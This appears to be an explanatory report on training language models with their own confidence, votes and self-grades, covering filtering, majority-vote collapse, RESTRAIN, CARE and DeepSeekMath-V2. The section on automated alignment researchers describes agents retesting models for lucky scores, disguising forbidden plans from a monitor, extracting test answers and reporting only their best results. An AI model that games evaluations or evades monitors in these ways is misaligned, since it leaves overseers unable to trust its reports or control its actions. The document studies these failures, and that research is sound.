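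The OverclaimBench results show how little such a filter can achieve. If a developer had kept only the reviews that didn't admit a gap, the share of complete reviews would have risen from about 32% to about 37%, assuming that no complete review admitted a gap. The figures may be better for ordinary work, since these tasks were deliberately difficult. In the runs that required subagents, 67.5% of the reviews were complete before filtering, and the same filter would have raised that to 69%. Almost all of the improvement over 37% therefore came from better work. The same arithmetic explains Aletheia's poor precision on the Erdős problems.

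A model may also fail to recognise some of its successes. If it reports only half of its correct attempts as correct, then at p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, 68% of the kept data is correct instead of 81%, and the developer has half as many correct examples.

Filtering can also make the reports worse. Every kept attempt ends with a claim of success, so a model trained on the full text learns to end its attempts that way. In an idealised case where the next version reproduces the kept data exactly, a model that began with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1 would then be right 81% of the time and claim success every time. A second round of filtering would remove nothing, so accuracy would stay at 81%, and users would get no warning about the other 19%. A developer could reduce this by cutting the reports out of the training text or by adding examples of accurate admissions of failure.

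### What a strict filter discards

A developer can lower f by keeping only the attempts the model is very confident in. But this also removes correct solutions to hard problems, which the model has the most to learn from.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 attempts right on easy problems and 50 of 1,000 right on hard problems. A loose filter keeps every correct attempt and 10% of the wrong ones. A strict filter keeps 1% of the wrong attempts, 90% of the correct easy ones and 20% of the correct hard ones.

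| Filter | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 50 | 950 | 48% |
| Loose | 900 | 10 | 50 | 95 | 90% |
| Strict | 810 | 1 | 10 | about 10 | 99% |

The strict filter's data are 99% correct, but about 98% of them come from problems that the model could already solve nine times out of ten. Only 10 correct solutions to hard problems remain, along with about as many wrong ones. The overall percentage correct, which is the usual measure, doesn't show how few solutions to hard problems remain or that about half of them are wrong, because easy problems make up nearly all the data.

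Sampling more attempts at the hard problems produces more correct solutions, but it doesn't raise the share of kept solutions that are correct. To collect 900 correct hard solutions under the loose filter, the model would need about 18,000 attempts, and the filter would also keep about 1,710 wrong ones. Raising that share requires a model that can tell its correct solutions to hard problems from its wrong ones.

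Strict training can make models reject correct work, as Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty of 10 did on difficult mathematics problems. A self-training procedure that selected its data with the same caution would have discarded those correct solutions.

### Confident errors in image classification

Researchers who train image classifiers met both difficulties before large language models were common. They often had a small set of labelled photographs and a much larger set without labels. A common approach is to train a network on the labelled photographs, have it classify the rest, and then train it on its most confident classifications, called *pseudo-labels*, as though a person had supplied them.

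Suppose a network labels a photograph of a wolf as a dog with 97% confidence, and the developer trains it on any of its labels above 95%. Training on the wrong label makes the network more certain that the photograph shows a dog, so the error passes the threshold more easily in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), call this *confirmation bias* and found that a simple form of pseudo-labeling overfits to its own wrong labels. They reduced the problem by putting a minimum number of labelled images in every training batch. They also blended pairs of images and their labels, which makes the network less likely to become too certain of any one label.

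Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (2021), attribute pseudo-labeling's weak results to poor calibration, because a badly calibrated network gives high confidence to many wrong labels. Besides requiring high confidence, they run the network several times with random parts switched off and accept a label only if its confidence varies little between runs. The labels that pass are better calibrated than the rest, so fewer errors enter training. The network also learns from *negative* labels, such as "this is not a ship", so it can use some images that it can't yet classify.

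The comparison with language models is imperfect because an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a language model may write a long proof. The second test also can't remove an error that the network makes in every run. Labelled images in each batch can correct such an error because they add information the network didn't produce.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Training can also maximise the model's confidence. In a *majority-vote reward*, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, the model answers a question several times, and each answer earns one point if it matches the most common answer and zero otherwise.

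In the earlier question about the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings*, three of ten sampled answers were Gimli. If the other seven name seven different dwarves, Gimli wins the vote and training makes the right answer more common. But if four of them name Thorin, Thorin wins. The average reward is then 0.4 and accuracy is 30%. As training makes Thorin more common, the reward can rise to 1 while accuracy falls to zero. The reward can't reveal the mistake because it measures only agreement.

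*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scores a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while its correctness, as judged externally, falls. If the reward is stated confidence, the model can raise it by stating higher confidence without changing its answers.

### AI systems' reports on AI research

An AI system's research report can influence the next model without becoming training text itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and answering confidently without knowing the answer.

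Five agents work on one fault at the same time. Each reads a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method, writes it up, trains the small model for about half an hour and posts the result to a forum that the others read. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, so an agent knows its earlier work only from a memory file. These records seem to help. In a run on sycophancy without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

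Bad entries in such a record can last. In an experiment described by Pu and colleagues, a tampered benchmark led an agent to add a standing instruction to its system to skip a check on the identity of websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

Chen and colleagues therefore didn't let the agents grade their own methods. A separate program tests each trained model, and the agents never see the test questions. They also don't know about another benchmark, which the researchers hold back to check whether improvements carry over. Each agent has to describe its method before it sees any results and can't revise the description afterwards. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, compares the description with the code and rejects the method if the two differ in substance.

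After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the transcripts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601. In 26 of these, an agent retested the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the best methods reported in the study.

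The true amount of cheating could be higher, because the monitor is the same model as the agents it checks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to show in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models. In earlier work, Claude extracted test answers from a remote server and reported only its best results.

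The repeated tests show how a record can mislead even when every score in it is real. The highest of several noisy scores overstates how good the method is, even in an honest search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score of the best method for each fault is biased upwards, because it was the top one of roughly 150. On the held-back benchmark, which is a better test, the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults.

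Comparisons can also mislead. On deception, Anthropic compares the best of Claude's many attempts with the average human proposal, and reports that Claude's best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one, and that the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

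Outsiders can check part of this study, because it relied largely on public benchmarks and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents. But the monitoring used Anthropic's own models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the interviewer and the judge in the simulated conversations that served as a final test.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to an AI system building its successor, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here the simulated conversations supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so they were no longer an independent test. The researchers also limit their claims to faults that a benchmark or automated audit can measure. On research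 that is harder to judge, an agent's mistaken account could pass every check.

### How much research do the models lead?

Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude carries out is also partly an AI system's report. In September 2026 the company published an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI had rated over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. At level 4, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5, full autonomy.

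Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If Claude overstated its work in those records, the Claude model doing the rating could repeat the overstatement, just as a main agent can repeat a subagent's false claim. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People read only a small part of what the company's agents do. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to humans. It is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, not inaccurate reports.

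METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the nearest thing to an outside check. METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. This is consistent with an index that has no work at level 5, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. The summary of METR's data reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* doesn't mention the index or its ratings.

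Asking the staff doesn't settle the matter either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Productivity and the pace of progress are different measures, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why METR found such answers hard to interpret.

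Other researchers can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this limitation in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

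Outside access can still change how people read a company's account of its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

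## What happens when a model's confidence is its reward

A developer who has no answer key can use the model's own confidence as the reward. Unlike RLCR, this method doesn't compare the confidence with a true answer, so training can only favour higher confidence. The most common version is the majority-vote reward, which gives a point to each attempt that matches the answer the model gives most often.

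### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 72. The right answer is 12, but a model that forgets to include 1 and 72 will get 10. The model attempts the problem eight times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. As in the standard method described earlier, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average.

| Sampled answers | Source of the reward | Average reward | Weight of each 12 | Weight of each 10 | Weight of the 8 |
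|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 12s, two 10s, one 8 | Majority vote | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Five 10s, two 12s, one 8 | Majority vote | 0.625 | −0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Five 10s, two 12s, one 8 | Answer key | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

When 12 wins the vote, the weights are the same as an answer key would give. When 10 wins, training discourages the two correct attempts, which an answer key would have strongly encouraged. The average reward is 0.625 in both cases.

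He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated updates lead. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If one round of training fully optimised the current reward, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous version. With β at 1, a probability of 62.5% rises to 82% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real updates go only part of the way. But He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 1, provided that the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. They call this *sharpening*, because training strengthens the preference the model started with. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains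 a similar proof. Neither result depends on whether the majority answer is right.

Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The vote is wrong about 27% of the time with nine samples and about 2% with 101. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is wrong about 73% of the time with nine samples and 98% with 101. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by unlucky samples from errors caused by the model's preference for a wrong answer. They can reduce the harm from unlucky samples, but they conclude that a wrong answer the model strongly prefers generally can't be detected without outside information.

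### Early gains, then collapse

Majority-vote training can nevertheless work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, taking the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on recent contest problems that weren't in any of them. Peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's with all three sets, and with two of them it matched the peak from training on true answers.

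The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy on the test problems at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the self-assigned reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns full reward because the vote only compares attempts at the same problem, and those attempts all give the same answer.

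*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end the model answered "1" almost every time, which was correct for about 2.4% of the problems. The paper's remedy is to have the reward directly train only the reasoning before the final answer. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a run with true rewards.

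Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They checked the model on 1% of the problems, about 170, for which they had true answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. A model can't earn more by giving every problem the same answer if the labels don't change along with it.
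- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the original model's attempts agreed most, which required no true answers. The model went through this set three times without collapsing, and it performed about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers.

The last remedy has the same drawback as a strict filter, since it leaves out the hard problems.

### Other confidence rewards

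A developer can also read confidence from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. A study by He and colleagues compared four rewards based on these probabilities with majority voting by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. In the table, a *token* is a word or piece of a word.

| Reward | What earns more | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Slow decline |
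| Self-certainty | Probabilities for the next token that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Ever shorter answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three failures. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.003%. The model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage but rewards repetition, because a phrase that the model has already written several times is easy to predict and raises the average.

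Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer, but performance still declined with longer training. He et al. varied four training settings across the five methods, and performance eventually fell under nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its preferred answer, but whether that answer was right did not change. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This fits the account of sharpening, in which the reward strengthens a belief but provides no way to correct it.

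Training on one problem can improve a model's answers to others even when the reward favors a wrong answer. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-rewarded attempt was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. In a larger test, they trained on 32 problems, almost all of which had a wrong majority answer. After training, the model's answers to these problems agreed more often and the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but accuracy on two contests improved.

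Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, it didn't collapse within 600 steps, but with 512 or more it did. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while a large one changes it everywhere. This makes confidence rewards more useful for *test-time training*, which adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 unlabelled problems of one contest improved accuracy on that contest and on another. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, though the model improved only slightly on a majority vote. They think the training stops by itself because every weight is zero once all the attempts at a problem give the same answer.

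He and colleagues also used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with true answers. They counted how many steps each of seven models lasted before its rewards almost never matched the true ones, and the models that lasted longer gained more. The test used less than a fifth as much computation as ordinary training. They say the test requires no true answers, but they define the collapse by comparing the model's rewards with true ones, so it seems to need some labelled problems.

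### Giving less weight to doubtful votes

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent collapse without using any true answers. Their method treats every answer the model gave as a possible label and gives more weight to the more common ones. If no answer appears at least three times in 16 attempts, it penalises every attempt. It also makes smaller updates on problems where the original model's attempts disagreed.

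Suppose the soft labels weight each answer by its share of the vote, which simplifies the formula Yu and colleagues use. When 10 wins the vote in the divisor example, each 10 then gets a training weight of +0.16 instead of +0.375, and each 12 gets −0.22 instead of −0.625. Training still moves the model towards the wrong answer, but it suppresses the right one much less.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and two science benchmarks after training on mathematics problems from DAPO.

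| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Fixed labels from the original model | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| True answers | 51.4% | 39.6% |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN scored within half a point of training with true answers, but only because it did better on the science questions. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the plain vote averaged 40.0%, RESTRAIN 46.1% and training with true answers 49.0%. In mathematics, the subject it trained on, RESTRAIN therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the plain vote and true answers.

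Yu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the soft labels, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Without the penalty, the average was 42.1%. The smaller updates on low-agreement problems mattered least. Without them, the average was 47.7% and the mathematics average didn't fall, so their benefit came from the science questions.

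All three parts respond to disagreement among the attempts. They can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, because the attempts then agree as much as they do when the model knows the answer well.

### Buying true answers where the vote misleads

If the model's own attempts can't reveal a confident mistake, a developer can pay for some correct answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. A model trained on all the majority votes collapsed, while one trained on only the correct ones stayed stable.

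They then asked which wrong votes do the most damage. For each problem, they measured the distance between the weights the attempts get from the vote and the weights they would get from the true answer. When 12 wins in the divisor example, the distance is 0. When 10 wins against two correct attempts, it is about 5.3, after the rescaling that the training method applies to the weights. If none of the eight attempts were correct, it would be about 2.8, because the true answer would then give every attempt a weight of zero. Knowing the true answer helps most when the vote suppresses correct attempts.

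The developer can't calculate this distance before obtaining the true answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts it. Two small classifiers use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and how its answers are split. One predicts which votes are reliable, and CARE keeps those as pseudo-labels. The other predicts which of the remaining votes would mislead the model most, and CARE gets true answers for those and discards the rest. The classifiers learn from the true answers CARE has already obtained.

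With true answers for 20% of the problems, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on the vote and training on a full answer key. Buying the same number of answers at random achieved almost nothing, because the model still trained on wrong votes for the other problems. Random buying worked better when the model trained only on the bought answers. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful votes, as well as from choosing which answers to buy. These scores are from the best version of each model during training,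 so they understate how much CARE helps a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The strongest evidence for majority-vote rewards suggests that the number of wrong votes matters less than what the errors have in common. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang start from the fact that each update combines the gradients from a whole batch of problems, so it affects the model's answers to all of them. They estimate that at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

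Suppose each of 100 problems contributes one unit towards better reasoning, and 30 of them have wrong votes that each add an error of two units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they combine like the steps of a random walk, to about 2 × √30, or 11 units, compared with 100 units of improvement. With 10,000 problems and the same share of wrong votes, the errors come to about 110 units, compared with 10,000. But if all the errors point the same way, they add up to 60 units for every 100 units of improvement, however large the batch.

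Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by calculating the update that majority votes would produce and the one that true answers would produce from the same attempts. They compared the directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. After correcting for noise, the estimates were between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.)

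They also deliberately added errors to the true rewards. In one version they reversed the rewards of randomly chosen attempts, and in the other they reversed those of the longest correct attempts and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Attempts with a wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
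| Errors from the length rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Errors from the length rule | 31% | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction of the update unchanged, while the length rule, with the same share of wrong rewards, nearly destroyed it. The length rule's errors add up because it rewards short attempts on every problem.

This helps explain how a model can improve on problems where its majority answer is wrong. Among 76 such problems in the first batch of a training run, the combined update was expected to improve accuracy on 82%. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had started out wrong, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. This result is consistent with the proof that training on one problem sharpens its majority answer, because the proof leaves out the effect of the other problems.

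Wilson and colleagues' result requires errors that differ from problem to problem, so it doesn't cover a misconception that affects many problems in the same way. They also say that the votes should come from the current model and that the problems should be varied and fresh. Votes from the original model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the true update. But Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes made long runs more stable, so a developer may have to trade speed for stability.

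The comparison of updates also leaves out problems where the attempts are all right or all wrong, because training on the true answers then produces no update. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 problems in the main batch. When every attempt is wrong, a majority vote can still reward one of the wrong answers. Such problems would be more common in a harder training set, and the near-perfect agreement doesn't show how majority voting would update the model on them.

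Although the updates at each step were similar, majority-vote training didn't produce as good a model as training on true answers. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by about 24 points, compared with 26 for training on true answers. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by only about 3 points, compared with 10. Majority-vote training mainly made the model more likely to give the answer that would already have won the vote. Over the same 20 steps, the gap between the model's self-assigned reward and its accuracy on the training problems grew from 9 to 15 points, so it became more overconfident even as it improved.

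These runs ended long before the point in training where Shafayat and colleagues' models collapsed. Over nine of the steps, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. If the errors continued to align, the theory would predict a collapse. Answering "1" to every problem is an extreme case of an error shared across problems.

Another reason for caution is that most of the training experiments with confidence rewards used Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues note can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gains may come from learning the expected answer format. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within about 40 steps.

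### Mistaken confidence and dishonest reports

Most of these failures begin with sincere mistakes. A model that writes 10 because it left out 1 and 72 isn't hiding the right answer. The mistakes on the 25 single problems are also sincere, as are the confident wrong majorities that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe and the wrong votes that RESTRAIN discounts, CARE replaces, and Wilson and colleagues find cancelling out. These methods infer the model's confidence from its answers or probabilities, not from what it says about itself, so training it to make honest statements wouldn't correct the reward.

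The late stage of collapse is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. When a model answers "1" to every problem, its agreement no longer shows what answer it would reach by working through each one. The answer could be dishonest if the model would answer differently when agreement wasn't rewarded, which is how the MASK benchmark identifies lies. None of the collapse experiments tested for this, so they show only that the model learned to earn the reward without solving the problems.

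One experiment, by He and colleagues, did use an explicit self-report as the reward. Models combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether their own solutions were correct, and received a reward when they judged them correct. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models learned to exploit the reward, but their accuracy later recovered, and the models kept getting better at the task. The experiment didn't distinguish dishonest verdicts from arithmetic mistakes. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one that works, which may be why the accuracy recovered.

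## A model trained to grade its own proofs

When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, asked a proof-writing model to prove a theorem and assess the proof in one response, the model tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could repair flaws that the verifier pointed out, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to apply the verifier's standard to its own proofs. This is the fullest published case of a model learning to assess itself honestly while judgements by models from the same family become training data.

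The model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Checking the final answer isn't enough, because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning and many theorems have no numerical answer.

### The verifier and the meta-verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

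They then used these scores to train a verifier with reinforcement learning. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any flaws and gives a score. Its reward is one minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians', so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof they scored 0 earns a reward of 0.5.

This reward doesn't depend on the flaws the verifier lists, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, cite an error that isn't there, and still earn full reward. The mathematicians therefore also rated some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the verifier's score. An analysis is rated 0 if all its alleged flaws are invented, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they are all real and justify the score.

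The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The researchers used the meta-verifier for both training and measurement, so mathematicians might have found a smaller improvement.

The meta-verifier doesn't penalise missed flaws. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Its task is therefore easier than the verifier's, since it only has to check the defects reported. But only an accurate score for the proof can then expose a missed flaw.

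### What an honest self-grade earns

The proof-writing model, or *generator*, starts as a copy of the trained verifier. It writes a proof, then evaluates the proof in the verifier's format and gives it a grade. If the response follows the format, the reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × grade accuracy × evaluation quality

The verifier assigns the proof score. Grade accuracy is one minus the gap between that score and the grade the generator gave its own proof. Evaluation quality is the meta-verification rating, which also comes from the verifier because it was trained both to score proofs and to do meta-verification.

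Suppose the proof is worthless and the verifier gives it 0, so the first term is 0. If the generator gives itself a perfect score, its grade accuracy is also 0 and so is its reward. If it gives itself 0 and correctly explains what is wrong, its reward is 0.24. The table shows other cases.

| Verifier's score | Self-grade | Flaws the generator describes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 |
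| 0 | 0 | Invented | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Real | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Real | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 1, by mistake | 0 | A real flaw that the verifier missed | 0.76 |

In the last case, the generator earns 0.24 less by being honest than the full reward it would have earned by claiming a perfect proof. Its prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", which is true only when the verifier finds the flaw. Confessions have the same weakness when their judge can't confirm an admission.

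Under this reward, a generator does better by trying than by giving up. Suppose it has a chance p of writing a perfect proof and otherwise writes a worthless one. If it tries its best but grades itself 0, it earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) on average, or 0.24 + 0.52p. If it deliberately writes a worthless proof and honestly admits it, it earns only 0.24, which is less whenever p is above 0. Under RLCR with a double penalty, by contrast, a model could gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

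If the generator claims a perfect score instead, it earns p on average, which is more than 0.24 + 0.52p when p is above one half, so it should claim a perfect score whether it is 55% or 95% sure. The grade accuracy term uses the absolute gap, which isn't a proper scoring rule, so the grade is a verdict rather than a calibrated probability. The generator can still express doubt in its written evaluation.

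### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier often missed them in a single reading. Labelled examples of such proofs would help the verifier, but mathematicians needed more and more time to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced them with repeated verification:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports flaws, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
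3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Suppose the verifier checks each proof 16 times independently, two valid analyses are enough for a low label, and the meta-verifier always confirms real flaws. The chance that a proof with one fatal flaw gets a low label then depends on how often the verifier detects the flaw.

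| Chance of noticing the flaw in one reading | Labelled as flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This procedure is stricter than a majority vote, because two confirmed objections can outweigh 14 approvals. But more readings can't reveal a flaw that the verifier always misses, and the next verifier would then learn to accept proofs with that flaw.

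In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely, so the researchers presumably discarded any proofs it left undecided. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement.

A similar project, *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows why such checks are necessary. It kept a proof only if five judgements from three general-purpose models all agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of these proofs, each with its own combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. The required agreement with human judgements rose from 75% to 90% over three rounds, and 12 groups failed to reach it. Agreement averaged 94.3% in the 18 groups that passed. Even unanimous models can therefore be unreliable on some kinds of proof. DeepSeek's verifier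 had special training, though, so its labels may have been better.

A formal proof checker can help label proof steps so that the labels don't rely only on a language model's judgment. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each proof step both in prose and in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. When a Lean step failed, that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". This produced about 152,000 labelled steps without human annotation.

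A correct step can also fail because of how the model wrote it in Lean. In an early audit, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that usually came from the translation into Lean. In each of the two largest remaining categories, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Despite this noise, a small verifier trained on these labels beat one trained on human step labels in four of five tests.

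### Results and who judged them

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Solved 5 of 6 problems | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Solved 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's final verifier |
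| 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Olympiad | Proofs with the best self-grades beat the average proof | DeepSeek's final verifier |

For each problem in the expert-judged results, the final generator wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts assessed only the highest-scoring proofs, so the results show what the model can achieve with this much search, not how often a single attempt succeeds.

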